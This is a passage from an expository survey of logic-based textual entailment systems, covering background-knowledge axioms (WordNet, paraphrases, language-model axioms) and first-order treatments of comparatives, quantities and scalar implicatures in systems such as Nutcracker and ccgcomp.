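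Bos and Markert, in *Combining Shallow and Deep NLP Methods for Recognizing Textual Entailment*, their paper for the challenge, examined the 30 proofs. Six of the correct ones used background knowledge. One of the seven wrong ones resulted directly from the axiom that if X is in Y, then X is located in Y. From "US presence puts Qatar in a delicate spot", the system concluded that Qatar is located in a delicate spot.

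Because proofs were rare, Bos and Markert added two weaker kinds of evidence. The first was word overlap, which measures how many of the hypothesis's words also appear in the text, whether exactly or as synonyms or related forms. Rare words count for more than common ones.

The second kind of evidence came from a model builder. If the text entails the hypothesis, a situation that makes both true should need no more individuals than one that makes the text true, so a small increase suggests an entailment even when the prover fails. In one pair, the text says that four Venezuelan firefighters died when their vehicle drifted onto the shoulder of a highway and struck a parked truck, and the hypothesis says that four firefighters were killed in a car accident. Vampire found no proof because no axiom stated that drifting off the road and hitting something is a car accident. But the model for the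 text had 11 individuals and the model for both sentences had 12, so the system correctly answered "true".

A decision tree, which is a learned sequence of yes-or-no tests, combined the evidence. Bos and Markert trained it on the 567 development pairs and reported these results on the test pairs:

| Evidence used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Proofs only | 52.0% |
| Word overlap and sentence length | 56.9% |
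| Proofs and model sizes | 56.2% |
| All of the above | 57.7% |
| All of the above, and the application the pair came from | 61.2% |

Word overlap's whole advantage came from one group of pairs, taken from news stories about the same events, where it was right 83% of the time. On the six other groups, its accuracy was between 48% and 53%. The best result also depended on the organisers' group labels, which ordinary text doesn't have. With these labels, the decision tree could learn to trust word overlap on one group and not on another.

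### What each kind of axiom added to Nutcracker

Bos later tested three kinds of axiom on RTE-2 and RTE-3. WordNet again supplied implications between words. For example, murdering is a kind of killing, so "Lennon was murdered by Mark David Chapman" entails "Mark David Chapman killed Lennon". For synonyms, the implication runs in both directions. Each predicate symbol also includes a part of speech and a sense number, so the verb "fly" and the noun for the insect have different symbols.

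The second kind consisted of hand-written modality axioms for verbs such as "know" and "say", which make the system treat the verb's object clause as true. Bos wrote similar axioms for "because", "although" and "when". A text that begins "When an earthquake rumbled off the coast of Hokkaido" therefore entails that an earthquake occurred there.

The third kind came from a 2012 master's thesis by Annisa Ihsani, who derived axioms automatically from RTE pairs with the answer "yes". The method looks for two names that occur in both sentences and extracts the pattern that links them. In one pair, the text states that Tilda Swinton has a prominent role as the White Witch, and the hypothesis is that she plays the part of the White Witch. Without the arguments for possible worlds, the resulting axiom is:

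∀x∀y∀z(∃e(have(e) ∧ agent(e, x) ∧ theme(e, y) ∧ role(y) ∧ as(y, z)) → ∃e(play(e) ∧ agent(e, x) ∧ theme(e, y) ∧ part(y) ∧ of(y, z)))

In words, if X has a role as Y, then X plays the part of Y. WordNet has no entry for this pattern because it relates only single words and fixed expressions. Ihsani filtered out bad axioms by testing new ones on sentence pairs with the answer "no", where they should not produce a proof.

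| Axioms added | Extra proofs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 12 | 11 |
| WordNet and modality | 21 | 18 |
| Learned from RTE pairs | 52 | 46 |

The second row appears to include the first, since Bos gives the 21 proofs for WordNet and modality axioms combined. The modality axioms would then account for nine proofs, seven of them correct. Bos doesn't make clear whether the 52 proofs in the last row include those 21. The full system found 113 proofs (100 correct) if they do, and 134 (118 correct) if they don't. Precision is about 88% either way, but the system finds fewer than one in ten of the entailments.

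The results may also overstate how well the learned axioms would work on new text. The axioms came from the RTE sets, and Bos does not specify whether they helped to prove the same pairs they were learned from.

### Bad translation or missing knowledge?

Researchers disagreed about why logical systems find so few entailments. In *Learning to recognize features of valid textual entailments*, MacCartney, Grenager and colleagues (2006) discussed three such systems, including Bos and Markert's, and blamed the translation into logic, writing that "few problem sentences can be accurately translated to logical form". Bos replied that his parser and formula builder produced a formula for nearly 98% of the RTE examples. In his view, the bottleneck was that nobody had a systematic way to produce background knowledge.

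The 98% figure is weak evidence for Bos's side because it is the share of examples that received any formula, and Bos notes that high coverage does not always mean high correctness. Nutcracker's high precision is not much better evidence. A garbled formula usually prevents a proof and only occasionally produces a false one, so the few proofs tend to come from sentences that the system translated well.

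Bos also left unanswered MacCartney and colleagues' second reason for the low recall, that logical entailment is a stricter standard than the one the RTE annotators applied. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis re-judged pairs from RTE-3, and their results show roughly how much each explanation can account for. Of the "yes" pairs they checked, 28% failed the strict test even with an added premise, so correct formulas would not lead to a proof. Another 43% needed an added premise to pass. A prover with correct formulas and knowledge of ordinary word meanings should find the remaining 29%.

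Nutcracker fell far short of 29%. Its 54 correct proofs cover about 3% of the entailments in RTE-2 and RTE-3, and the WordNet and modality axioms raise this to less than 5%. Missing knowledge still explains part of the gap, because a human judge who knows that murder is killing may not think of it as an unstated premise. Bad parses and bad formulas probably explain much of the rest. On these numbers, Bos was right that missing knowledge is the largest single cause. MacCartney and colleagues were right about strictness and probably partly right about translation.

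### Choosing axioms in advance

Bos uses triggers to limit the background knowledge given to the prover, because WordNet alone yields a very large number of axioms and irrelevant ones slow the search. Each predicate in the formula for the text or the hypothesis triggers the axioms associated with it. Predicates in those axioms do not trigger further axioms, since a chain reaction could load the entire knowledge base.

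A trigger can miss a relevant fact. Bos and Markert's system took the sentence "Lyon is actually the gastronomic capital of France" and proved that Lyon is the capital of France, because it dropped "gastronomic" as it would drop any other adjective. Bos and Markert suggest that the system would have avoided this mistake if it had used the facts that Paris is the capital of France and that a country has at most one capital. The system did not select these facts because neither sentence mentions Paris.

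The two facts would probably not have been enough. Adding an axiom can't cancel a proof, because whatever followed from the old premises still follows from the larger set. With the facts about Paris, the system could only have found that the formula for the text contradicts the background knowledge. When it found such a contradiction, it discarded the axioms and tried again without them, so it would have found the same false proof.

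Axioms can also create contradictions in perfectly good premises. Suppose the premise is that a black and white dog naps. Its formula contains black(x) and white(x). WordNet lists "black" and "white" as antonyms, so a system that turns antonyms into axioms adds:

∀x(black(x) → ¬white(x))

From black(x), the axiom lets the prover derive ¬white(x), which contradicts white(x). Any hypothesis then follows by the principle of explosion. SICK problem 199, which involves a black and white motorcycle, has the same difficulty. The axiom is reasonable if it means that nothing is both black and white all over, but the formula for the premise does not represent the fact that each colour covers only part of the motorcycle.

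Haruta and colleagues' system runs this risk because it looks up relations between the words and adds all the resulting axioms before the proof begins. In their tests, the axioms still helped more than they hurt. On the 691 MED problems that require word knowledge, adding the axioms raised accuracy from 67% to 91%. Always giving the most common answer would score 63%. On SICK, the axioms raised accuracy from 76% to 82%.

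The axioms made almost no difference elsewhere. Accuracy stayed the same on HANS, on CAD and on the MED problems that need no word knowledge, and rose by one point on the quantifier section of FraCaS. This is what we would expect if the axioms supply only word knowledge.

MED also illustrates an advantage of axioms over rules for replacing words. The single axiom that every dove is a bird supports the step from doves to birds after "some" and from birds to doves after "few". The formulas determine the direction, so the knowledge source needs only one entry.

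### Searching for an axiom when the proof is stuck

Abduction is reasoning backwards from a conclusion to the assumptions that would support it. Weighted abduction, an early form, lets a prover assume whatever it is missing but adds a penalty for each assumption. The total penalty indicates how doubtful the entailment is. According to MacCartney and colleagues, this method amounts to matching words and their grammatical links one by one unless it also has a good supply of axioms. They point out that "Sharon warns Arafat could be targeted for assassination" would yield "Arafat targeted for assassination" with no penalty, because every part of the hypothesis has a match in the text and the method does not account for the effect of "could".

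Martínez-Gómez, Mineshima and colleagues (2017), in *On-demand Injection of Lexical Knowledge for Recognising Textual Entailment*, use a stricter form. Their system, built on ccg2lambda, looks for an axiom only when a proof gets stuck, and it adds the axiom only if a dictionary supports it. The prover is Coq, which works through the hypothesis piece by piece. Their example has the premise "A black and white dog naps" and the hypothesis "A black and white dog sleeps":

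1. The system splits the premise into five facts: dog(x₁), white(x₁), black(x₁), nap(v₁) and subj(v₁) = x₁. Here v₁ is the event.
2. It splits the hypothesis into five subgoals: dog(x₂), white(x₂), black(x₂), sleep(v₂) and subj(v₂) = x₂.
3. The facts about the dog prove the first three subgoals, with x₁ for x₂. The fact about the subject proves the last one, with v₁ for v₂.
4. The subgoal sleep(v₁) remains. No fact matches it, so the system looks for facts that share an argument with it and have a different predicate. It finds nap(v₁).
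5. The system looks up "nap" and "sleep" in WordNet, finds that napping is a kind of sleeping, and adds the axiom ∀v(nap(v) → sleep(v)).
6. It restarts the proof, which now succeeds.

The premise proves both subgoals directly, so the system never looks up "black" and "white". This avoids the contradiction that adding the antonym axiom in advance would cause.

Event semantics makes the axioms simpler. "Greet" takes an object and "move" need not, so the two verbs would have different numbers of arguments in a notation such as greet(john, mary). The axiom ∀v(greet(v) → move(v)) is enough to link them when each verb is a predicate of an event alone.

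Martínez-Gómez and colleagues compared this method with a naive one that adds an axiom for every WordNet relation between a premise word and a hypothesis word. They also tried adding VerbOcean, a list of 22,306 verb relations extracted from the web. The table gives the results on the SICK test problems, with precision and recall covering both "yes" and "no" answers.

| Axioms | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
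|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 46.5% | 76.7% |
| WordNet, naive | 93.0% | 59.7% | 81.0% |
| WordNet, on demand | 97.1% | 62.1% | 83.0% |
| WordNet and VerbOcean, on demand | 97.0% | 63.6% | 83.1% |

On-demand search beats the naive method on all three measures, most clearly on errors. About 7% of the naive method's definite answers are wrong, compared with 3% when the system looks for facts only after a proof gets stuck. VerbOcean raises accuracy by only about eight problems out of 4,927. The on-demand method calls the prover more often, 10.7 times per problem instead of 3.7, but an average call takes only 10 milliseconds.

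The experiment also bears on the dispute between Bos and MacCartney. The on-demand WordNet axioms raised recall by almost 16 percentage points, while using two parsers instead of C&C alone raised it by less than four. The system therefore lost more proofs on SICK to missing word knowledge than to its choice of parser. Correct trees might have helped more than a second imperfect parser, as they did in the JSeM experiment that Yoshikawa cites.

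The system still adds some wrong axioms. For the SICK premise "A biker is wearing gear which is black" and the hypothesis "A biker wearing black is breaking the gears", it added the axiom that wearing is breaking and answered "yes" instead of "unknown". This happened because the system considers every sense of a word, and in one sense "wear" means damage from long use. The check for a shared argument didn't block the axiom, because both verbs have the gear as their object. Martínez-Gómez and colleagues describe such cases as rare, and the precision of 97% supports this.

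### From words to phrases

Far more often, the system finds no axiom. WordNet treats playing and strumming as two kinds of the same activity, so it does not support the step from "A man is playing a guitar" to "A man is strumming a guitar", which SICK labels as an entailment. Accepting every such pair would be a mistake, because standing and running are related in the same way. The system also could not get from "on a stage" to "onstage", or from "the tall and green grass" to "a field", because these steps need axioms for phrases rather than single words.

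The Paraphrase Database (PPDB) is a large collection of words and phrases with similar meanings. Bjerva, Bos and colleagues (2014), in *The Meaning Factory*, used it in a version of Nutcracker that they entered in SemEval 2014, a competition that used SICK as its test set. If the system found neither a proof nor a contradiction, it used the paraphrases to rewrite the first sentence and tried again, rather than turning them into axioms. For example, it replaced "a pair of kids" with "two kids", the wording of the second sentence.

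The system applied a paraphrase only if the phrase to be replaced had at most four words, no word of the replacement already occurred in the first sentence, and every word of the replacement occurred in the second. A larger edition of the paraphrase database, PPDB, sharply reduced precision, and smaller editions reduced recall.

With WordNet axioms but no paraphrases, accuracy on SICK was 77.6%. Paraphrasing raised it to 79.6%. A statistical classifier then raised it to 81.6% by relabelling as entailments some of the pairs that the prover had left as neutral, based only on a score for how closely related the two sentences were.

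Ellie Pavlick and colleagues put PPDB relations into axioms in a 2015 study that Martínez-Gómez and colleagues cite. WordNet axioms raised Nutcracker's accuracy on SICK from 74.3% to 77.5%, and PPDB relations, which a trained classifier had sorted by type, brought it to 78.6%. Martínez-Gómez and colleagues object that this method ignores where the words occur in the logical problem. They got a larger gain from WordNet alone by using the proof to guide the search.

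The highest SICK score in their comparison, 85.1%, belongs to a system by Islam Beltagy and colleagues (2016) that attaches probabilities to formulas. It aligns the parts of the two sentences and uses a trained classifier to decide whether each leftover phrase of the premise entails its counterpart in the hypothesis. With WordNet, PPDB and some hand-written rules instead of that classifier, the system scored 80.4%. The classifier therefore helped more than those resources did, although it needs training data, unlike the on-demand method.

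*Acquisition of Phrase Correspondences using Natural Deduction Proofs* (2018) extends on-demand abduction in ccg2lambda from words to phrases. It aims to use the proof to work out which phrases in the premise correspond to which phrases in the hypothesis. The system can then use phrase axioms alone or with the earlier word axioms.

Once the system has used the proof to pick out two phrases, it still has to decide whether one entails the other. In *Visual Denotations for Recognizing Textual Entailment*, Han, Martínez-Gómez and Mineshima (2017) found that PPDB covers too few phrases despite its size, and that methods based on word statistics often fail to recognise entailments between phrases, so they used images as another source of evidence. The idea is that a picture of tall green grass is often a picture of a field, even if no dictionary links the two expressions.

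Tomihari and Yanaka (2023), in *Logic-Based Inference With Phrase Abduction Using Vision-and-Language Models*, replaced the image comparison with neural networks trained on both pictures and text. Their Japanese conference paper, *論理推論におけるVision-and-Languageモデルを用いたフレーズ間知識の補完* (2023), describes how the system takes candidate phrases from the proof, represents each as an image or as a list of numbers inside the network, and compares the representations. The comparison includes a measure that depends on direction as well as similarity, because similarity is the same in both directions and cannot capture that "dog" entails "animal" but not the reverse. Adding phrase knowledge in this way improved accuracy on SICK.

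### Learning and storing relations

A larger knowledge base usually slows a system down because there is more to search. Yoshikawa addressed this with knowledge base completion, which predicts missing entries in a database. Each entry is a triple of two words and the relation between them, such as "nap", "is a kind of" and "sleep". A model trained on these triples learns to score any triple, including those missing from the database. When a proof gets stuck, the system can use the model to score a triple instead of searching the database.

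Yoshikawa also built the search for axioms into Coq as a tactic, a command that automates part of a proof. Martínez-Gómez and colleagues had suggested this improvement because their program had to restart the proof after each new axiom. In Yoshikawa's experiments, adding more knowledge improved inference accuracy without slowing the system down. He tested it on SICK and on LexSICK, a new set of problems about word meaning.

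Ihsani's axioms came from patterns that recur in labelled pairs. *Learning as Abduction* (2020) also uses labelled pairs, but it runs a theorem prover in reverse. Given two sentences and the correct answer, the prover searches for the relations between words that would best explain that answer, then keeps them for new problems. The method raised the prover's performance on SICK by 1.4% and kept precision above 94%. Because the relations are learned from the labels, an annotator's loose judgment can produce a false axiom.

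### Axioms from language models

Language models could supply the kind of fact that WordNet lacks, for example that a vehicle has had a car accident if it drifts off the road and hits a truck. *Commonsense on Demand* (2025) tested how reliable such facts are. Two models, Llama-3.1-70B and gpt-oss-120b, wrote commonsense axioms for problems from two large NLI datasets, SNLI and ANLI. The ANLI problems are adversarial, meaning that people wrote them to make models fail.

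The two models differed substantially in how often their axioms were true, and both wrote less factual axioms for ANLI than for SNLI. The models then answered the problems without the axioms, with them, or with a selection of them. Using a selection improved results the most, by between 3.87% and 8.5%. But the selection relied on a judgment of which axioms would help. *Commonsense on Demand* describes making that choice without oracle signals (information a real system would not have) as an unsolved problem. Newer models may well write better axioms, but a system will still have to choose among them.

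In this experiment, a language model also did the reasoning, so the gains do not carry over directly to a theorem prover. A language model can disregard an axiom that makes no sense in context, whereas a prover treats every axiom as true, even one that contradicts the premise. An axiom in English would also have to be translated into the same predicates used in the formulas for the two sentences. If the axiom mentions a "crash" and the hypothesis an "accident", the prover needs another axiom to connect them.

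## How can first-order logic handle comparison, quantity and time?

"Most boys ran" is true if the boys who ran outnumber the boys who did not. The standard analysis, which Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper published in 1981, treats "most" as a relation between two sets, here the boys and the runners. "Many", "few" and "more than five" are relations of the same kind. First-order logic cannot quantify over sets, and no first-order formula built only from boy(x) and run(x) means "most boys ran".

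"Former" causes a similar difficulty. A red squirrel is red and is a squirrel, so two predicates are enough, but a former student is not a student, so "former" has to operate on the property of being a student. Comparatives are also awkward, because without further axioms a predicate such as taller(ann, bob) has no connection to "Ann is 170 cm tall" or "Bob is tall".

Higher-order logic can express comparison, quantity and time. Haruta and colleagues stay with first-order logic because its provers are faster and, in their view, higher-order provers tend to depend on hand-coded rules. Their system, ccgcomp, adds degrees of height and groups of things to the logic as new kinds of individual, so ∀ and ∃ can range over them.

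### Degrees as individuals

Haruta and colleagues use a typed first-order logic in which integers serve as degrees. A gradable adjective, one that allows "very" or "more", relates an individual to a degree. For example, tall(x, δ) means that x's height is at least δ. If Ann is 170 cm tall, then tall(ann, 170) and tall(ann, 169) are true, and tall(ann, 171) is false.

"Ann is taller than Bob" then becomes:

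∃δ(tall(ann, δ) ∧ ¬tall(bob, δ))

"Ann is taller than Bob" can mean that there is a degree of height that Ann reaches and Bob does not. If Ann is 170 cm tall and Bob is 165 cm, any degree from 166 to 170 makes the formula true. Linguists call this the A-not-A analysis. Another analysis compares the greatest degrees that Ann and Bob reach, using an operator that takes a function as its argument. *A CCG-based Compositional Semantics and Inference System for Comparatives* uses A-not-A because that analysis needs only first-order formulas.

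Related constructions have similar formulas:

| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Ann is tall. | tall(ann, θ) |
| Ann is as tall as Bob. | ∀δ(tall(bob, δ) → tall(ann, δ)) |
| Ann is less tall than Bob. | ∃δ(¬tall(ann, δ) ∧ tall(bob, δ)) |
| Ken is 2 inches taller than Harry. | ∀δ(tall(harry, δ) → tall(ken, δ + 2)) |
| Ken is taller than 4 feet. | ∃δ(tall(ken, δ) ∧ 4 < δ) |

In the first row, θ is the threshold for counting as tall. It can depend on a comparison class, the group the speaker compares the individual with. "Mickey is a small animal" means that Mickey is an animal and is small by the threshold for animals, written θ_small(animal). If the sentence names no class, the system uses the class of everything.

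Some adjectives also need the noun because it limits the respect in which they apply. "John is a fatter politician than Bill" entails "John is fatter than Bill", but "John is a cleverer politician than Bill" does not entail "John is cleverer than Bill", because John may be cleverer than Bill only at politics. For "clever", the system combines the noun and the degree into a single argument, as in clever(john, np(politician, δ)), which means John is clever as a politician to at least degree δ. The hypothesis instead contains np(U, δ), where U is the class of everything, so the formulas do not match and the prover finds no proof.

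Haruta and colleagues represent "Peter is a former student" as former(student(peter)) and add the axiom ∀x(former(F(x)) → ¬F(x)), where F stands for any noun. Strictly, a first-order predicate cannot take a statement such as student(peter) as its argument. A first-order version could use a separate predicate and axiom for each noun, such as ∀x(former-student(x) → ¬student(x)).

The system therefore has to classify adjectives, and it distinguishes six kinds. It uses a lexicon of positive and negative words to separate adjectives like "tall" from those like "short". For the other distinctions, the team wrote rules for the adjectives that occur in FraCaS, so any other adjective of the "clever" or "former" kind would need a new rule.

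### Getting the degrees into the formula

The 2019 version gave the suffix "-er" a lambda term of its own:

λA.λQ.λx.∃δ(A(δ)(x) ∧ ¬Q(A(δ)))

A stands for the adjective and Q for the noun phrase after "than". With λδ.λx.tall(x, δ) for A and λF.F(bob) for Q, the term reduces to λx.∃δ(tall(x, δ) ∧ ¬tall(bob, δ)), and "Ann" supplies the value of x.

That version used hand-made CCG trees. Parsers trained on CCGbank treat "taller" as one word, so the 2022 system gives "tall" and "taller" the same term. The tree-editing rules insert a silent threshold word in "Ann is tall", a silent word that adds ∃δ for "taller", and another that adds ∀δ for "as tall as". The negation in "taller than" comes from "than".

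*Combining Event Semantics and Degree Semantics for Natural Language Inference* (2020) added events to the system to handle adverbs. Events can then have degrees as well. "Jim sang better than Mary" means that there was an event of Jim singing and an event of Mary singing, and the first reached a degree of goodness that the second did not.

### Four axioms about degrees

The prover does not know that someone who is at least 170 cm tall is also at least 160 cm tall. Haruta and colleagues supply such facts with four axioms, in which P stands for a positive adjective such as "tall" and N for a negative one such as "short":

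- **(up)** ∀x∀δ₁(P(x, δ₁) → ∀δ₂(δ₂ ≤ δ₁ → P(x, δ₂)))
- **(down)** ∀x∀δ₁(N(x, δ₁) → ∀δ₂(δ₁ ≤ δ₂ → N(x, δ₂)))
- **(sup)** ∀x∃δ₁(P(x, δ₁) ∧ ¬∃δ₂(δ₁ < δ₂ ∧ P(x, δ₂)))
- **(inf)** ∀x∃δ₁(N(x, δ₁) ∧ ¬∃δ₂(δ₂ < δ₁ ∧ N(x, δ₂)))

Anyone who is tall to some degree is tall to every lower degree (up), and anyone who is short to some degree is short to every higher one (down). Everyone has a greatest degree of tallness (sup) and a least degree of shortness (inf). P and N stand for adjectives, and the system writes out a copy of each axiom for every relevant adjective in the problem, so the prover receives ordinary first-order formulas and never has to quantify over adjectives.

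The linguist Ewan Klein's Consistency Postulate follows from the first two axioms. For any gradable adjective A:

∀x∀y(∃d(A(x, d) ∧ ¬A(y, d)) → ∀δ(A(y, δ) → A(x, δ)))

If x exceeds y at one degree, then x reaches every degree that y reaches. In other words, "taller than" entails "at least as tall as". The proof for a positive adjective is short:

1. Suppose that at some degree d, A(x, d) is true and A(y, d) is false.
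2. Take any degree δ that y reaches, so that A(y, δ) is true.
3. If d ≤ δ, then (up) gives A(y, d), which contradicts step 1. So δ < d.
4. From A(x, d) and δ < d, (up) gives A(x, δ).

For a negative adjective, the same argument works with (down) and the inequalities reversed.

The derivation does not work in the other direction. If only one person exists, for example, the postulate is trivially true, while (up) can still be false. Zymla and colleagues, who rebuilt this analysis in their own system, point out that problems without any comparative can need (up) or (down). In one FraCaS problem, all mice are small animals and Mickey is a large mouse, and the question is whether Mickey is a large animal. The answer is no:

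1. Mickey is a mouse and therefore a small animal, so small(mickey, θ_small(animal)) is true.
2. An axiom for antonyms states that nothing is both small and large to the same degree. So large(mickey, θ_small(animal)) is false.
3. Another axiom puts the threshold for large animals above the one for small animals. If Mickey were a large animal, (up) would make large(mickey, θ_small(animal)) true, which contradicts step 2.

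The axiom (sup) is necessary for sentences with a measured difference. "Ken is 2 inches taller than Harry" should entail "Ken is taller than Harry". By (sup), Harry has a greatest degree h. The premise gives tall(ken, h + 2), so Ken reaches a degree that Harry does not, as the hypothesis requires. Without (sup), there would be a countermodel in which Harry and Ken are both infinitely tall.

### Eleven orders

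For numbers, Haruta and colleagues let variables stand for groups as well as single things. The predicate many(x, n) means that x consists of at least n things, and "more" is the comparative of "many". FraCaS-241 combines a count with a full clause after "than":

- Premise 1: ITEL won more orders than APCOM lost.
- Premise 2: APCOM lost ten orders.
- Hypothesis: ITEL won at least eleven orders.

The formulas are easier to read with won(itel, x) as an abbreviation for ∃e(win(e) ∧ subj(e) = itel ∧ obj(e) = x), and lost(apcom, x) for the corresponding statement about losing:

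Premise 1: ∃δ(∃x(order(x) ∧ many(x, δ) ∧ won(itel, x)) ∧ ¬∃x(order(x) ∧ many(x, δ) ∧ lost(apcom, x)))

Premise 2: ∃x(order(x) ∧ many(x, 10) ∧ lost(apcom, x))

Hypothesis: ∃x(order(x) ∧ many(x, 11) ∧ won(itel, x))

The first premise has the same form as "Ann is taller than Bob": there is a number that ITEL's wins reach and APCOM's losses do not. The proof uses (up) for "many" twice:

1. By premise 1, there are a number d and a group w of at least d orders that ITEL won, and APCOM did not lose any group of at least d orders.
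2. By premise 2, there is a group k of at least ten orders that APCOM lost.
3. Suppose d ≤ 10. Then (up) turns many(k, 10) into many(k, d), so APCOM did lose a group of at least d orders. This contradicts step 1, so d > 10.
4. Because d is an integer, d ≥ 11.
5. From many(w, d), (up) gives many(w, 11). ITEL won w, so the hypothesis is true.

Step 4 depends on Vampire's built-in arithmetic. With fractions as degrees, d could be 10.5 and the proof would fail.

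In *Logical Inferences with Comparatives and Generalized Quantifiers*, Haruta, Mineshima and Bekki (2020) listed FraCaS-241 among the hard cases that contributed to the low score of their system's first fully automatic version. The difficulty was the clause "APCOM lost", whose verb has no object. By 2022 the system could solve the problem, but the two other logic-based systems in the comparison could not.

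### "Most" and "exactly two"

Groups also make "most" expressible. "Most apples are red" becomes:

∃δ(∃x(apple(x) ∧ red(x) ∧ many(x, δ)) ∧ ¬∃y(apple(y) ∧ ¬red(y) ∧ many(y, δ)))

For some number δ, there is a group of at least δ red apples but no group of at least δ apples that are not red. So the red apples outnumber the others. This is the A-not-A pattern again, with red apples in place of Ann and the other apples in place of Bob. "At least half of the apples are red" has the pattern of "as tall as":

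∀δ(∃y(apple(y) ∧ ¬red(y) ∧ many(y, δ)) → ∃x(apple(x) ∧ red(x) ∧ many(x, δ)))

"Most" therefore entails "at least half" by the same reasoning that proves the Consistency Postulate. "Less than half" is the negation of "at least half", so it contradicts "most". Proving that "Most apples are red" entails "Most apples are red or green" requires no axioms about degrees.

The treatment of groups is incomplete. In the formula for "most", ¬red(y) has to mean that no apple in the group is red, but under ordinary negation it means only that the group is not entirely red. If there were nine red apples and one green one, the group of all ten would then count as ten apples that are not red, and "Most apples are red" would be false. Haruta and colleagues note the intended meaning but leave its implementation to future work.

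This rarely affects the prover, since no axiom states that such a mixed group exists. But the four axioms also do not yield "There are at least eight apples" from "There are five red apples and three green apples", because none of them states that two groups together make a larger one.

"Mary read exactly two books" adds an upper limit. With read(mary, x) as another abbreviation, the formula is:

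∃x(book(x) ∧ many(x, 2) ∧ read(mary, x)) ∧ ∀x∀δ(book(x) ∧ many(x, δ) ∧ read(mary, x) → δ ≤ 2)

The first half means that Mary read at least two books. The second half means that no group of books she read has more than two members.

### When "two" means exactly two

"Mary read two books" normally suggests that she did not read three. Linguists call this a scalar implicature. The listener infers it by assuming that a speaker who knew Mary had read three books would have said so. In its basic setting, ccgcomp ignores implicatures and gives the sentence only the first half of the formula above.

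In a second setting, 23 further tree-editing rules insert a silent "exactly". The rules leave it out in these environments, where the implicature normally disappears:

- **Negation.** "Peter didn't solve ten problems" means that he solved fewer than ten. With "exactly", the sentence would be true if he had solved twelve.
- **Noun phrases with "few" or "fewer than"**, as in "Few boys had three cookies".
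- **If-clauses**, as in "If Andy is 5 feet tall, he is taller than Bob".
- **The noun phrase after "every".** "Every student who solved 10 problems passed" also covers a student who solved eleven.

The same rules apply to measurements and to "as tall as". Suppose John is 5 cm shorter than Bob and Bob is 170 cm tall. Whether John is 165 cm tall is unknown in the basic setting, because "170 cm tall" means at least 170 cm. With the silent "exactly", the answer is yes.

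Haruta and colleagues call this an initial attempt. The rules use only the sentence's grammar, but implicatures also depend on the conversation. Someone who needs five dollars for a ticket and says "I have five dollars" does not necessarily mean exactly five. On CAD, which the team wrote, the second setting raised accuracy from 82% to 92%. The 29 problems labeled separately for strict and conversational meaning are a natural test of that setting. The rules may fit news text less well.

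The system uses a similar check of the environment to choose between two meanings of "any". It translates "any" with ∃ in "Bob did not take any exams" and with ∀ in "Any owl hunts mice".

### What arithmetic costs

Arithmetic makes neutral answers harder to confirm. FraCaS-231 has the premise "ITEL won more orders than APCOM did" and the hypothesis "APCOM won some orders". The hypothesis does not follow, because APCOM may have won none. But a finite model builder cannot confirm this, because every model of these formulas contains infinitely many integers. So for problems with degrees, an "unknown" answer usually has to rest on a failed proof search.

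Adding integers also makes a failed search weaker evidence that an inference is invalid. In plain first-order logic, a fair search can find a proof of every valid inference, but no proof method can do so once the logic combines integers with arbitrary predicates over them. The proofs Vampire finds are still sound.

Using integers for lengths can also give wrong results. If the unit is a foot, "Ken is taller than 4 feet" means that Ken's height is a whole number of feet above 4. By (up), he is at least 5 feet tall, which is false if he is 4 feet 6 inches. A smaller unit would reduce the problem. Haruta and colleagues mention that the format also offers rational and real numbers, which would suit heights, but counts have to remain integers, as FraCaS-241 shows.

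### Failures of ccgcomp

Most of the errors that Haruta and colleagues describe for comparatives arise before the proof, when the system builds the wrong formula for a sentence that the logic could express.

**Missing verbs.** "APCOM has a more important customer than ITEL" can mean that APCOM has a customer more important than ITEL is, or that it has a more important customer than ITEL has. FraCaS-244 tests the first reading and FraCaS-245 the second, and each has the answer "yes". The two formulas differ only in the part after the negation:

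∃δ(∃x(customer(x) ∧ has(apcom, x) ∧ important(x, δ)) ∧ ¬(customer(itel) ∧ important(itel, δ)))

∃δ(∃x(customer(x) ∧ has(apcom, x) ∧ important(x, δ)) ∧ ¬∃y(customer(y) ∧ has(itel, y) ∧ important(y, δ)))

The system always builds the first formula, so it fails FraCaS-245. The 2019 version solved both problems with two entries for "more", but the researchers supplied the trees by hand. An automatic system has to find both readings in one sentence.

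**Mismatched thresholds.** One SICK problem has the premise "A man is holding a small animal in one hand" and the hypothesis "A man is holding an animal, which is small, in one hand". The two sentences mean the same, but "small" stands directly before "animal" only in the premise. The premise therefore contains θ_small(animal), whereas the hypothesis contains the threshold for everything, θ_small(U). No axiom relates the two numbers, so the proof fails because of the same comparison class that makes the mouse problem solvable.

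In the two-adjective comparison "Chris is more happy than Alex is sad", the parser treats "Alex is sad" as a complete sentence. Its formula is sad(alex, θ_sad), which has no open degree to compare with Chris's happiness. First-order logic can still express this kind of comparison. *A CCG-based Compositional Semantics and Inference System for Comparatives* gives a formula for "Mary is taller than the bed is long" that is true if some degree is a height that Mary reaches and a length that the bed does not.

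By default, the system gives words such as "every", "some" and "and" wide scope when they follow "than". This works for "Mary is taller than every student", but not for "Mary is taller than Harry or Bob". The second sentence normally means that Mary is taller than both men, but the system produces the weaker claim that she is taller than at least one of them.

### Japanese comparatives

Mikami and colleagues built a Japanese counterpart, ccg-jcomp, with the same stages. They could not simply translate the English templates, because Japanese comparatives differ from English ones in form and meaning.

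Japanese has no equivalent of "-er" or "more", so the adjective *omoi* has the same form in *Taro-wa omoi* ("Taro is heavy") and *Taro-wa Jiro yori omoi* ("Taro is heavier than Jiro"). The system therefore gives *omoi* one meaning, and *yori* ("than") supplies both the quantifier over degrees and the negation. When a sentence has no *yori* or similar expression, the system inserts a silent word, *cmp*, which supplies the threshold θ.

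The second difference concerns equatives, sentences of the "as heavy as" type. In English, "Taro is as heavy as Jiro" means that Taro is at least as heavy. The Japanese sentence with *onaji kurai* ("about the same") means only that their weights are close, and Taro may be slightly lighter. Mikami and colleagues introduce a constant δ for a small difference and use this formula:

∀d₁∀d₂(¬(heavy(taro, d₁) ↔ heavy(jiro, d₁)) ∧ ¬(heavy(taro, d₂) ↔ heavy(jiro, d₂)) → |d₁ − d₂| < δ)

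The sign ↔ means "if and only if". Any degree that only one of the two men reaches lies in the gap between their weights. The formula requires any two such degrees to be less than δ apart.

If Jiro is heavy and Taro weighs about the same, Taro should count as heavy too. This needs a further axiom, heavy(x, θ − δ) ↔ heavy(x, θ + δ), for every x. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Jiro is heavy, so heavy(jiro, θ) is true. By (up), so is heavy(jiro, θ − δ), and the new axiom gives heavy(jiro, θ + δ).
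2. Suppose heavy(taro, θ) is false. By (up), heavy(taro, θ + δ) is also false.
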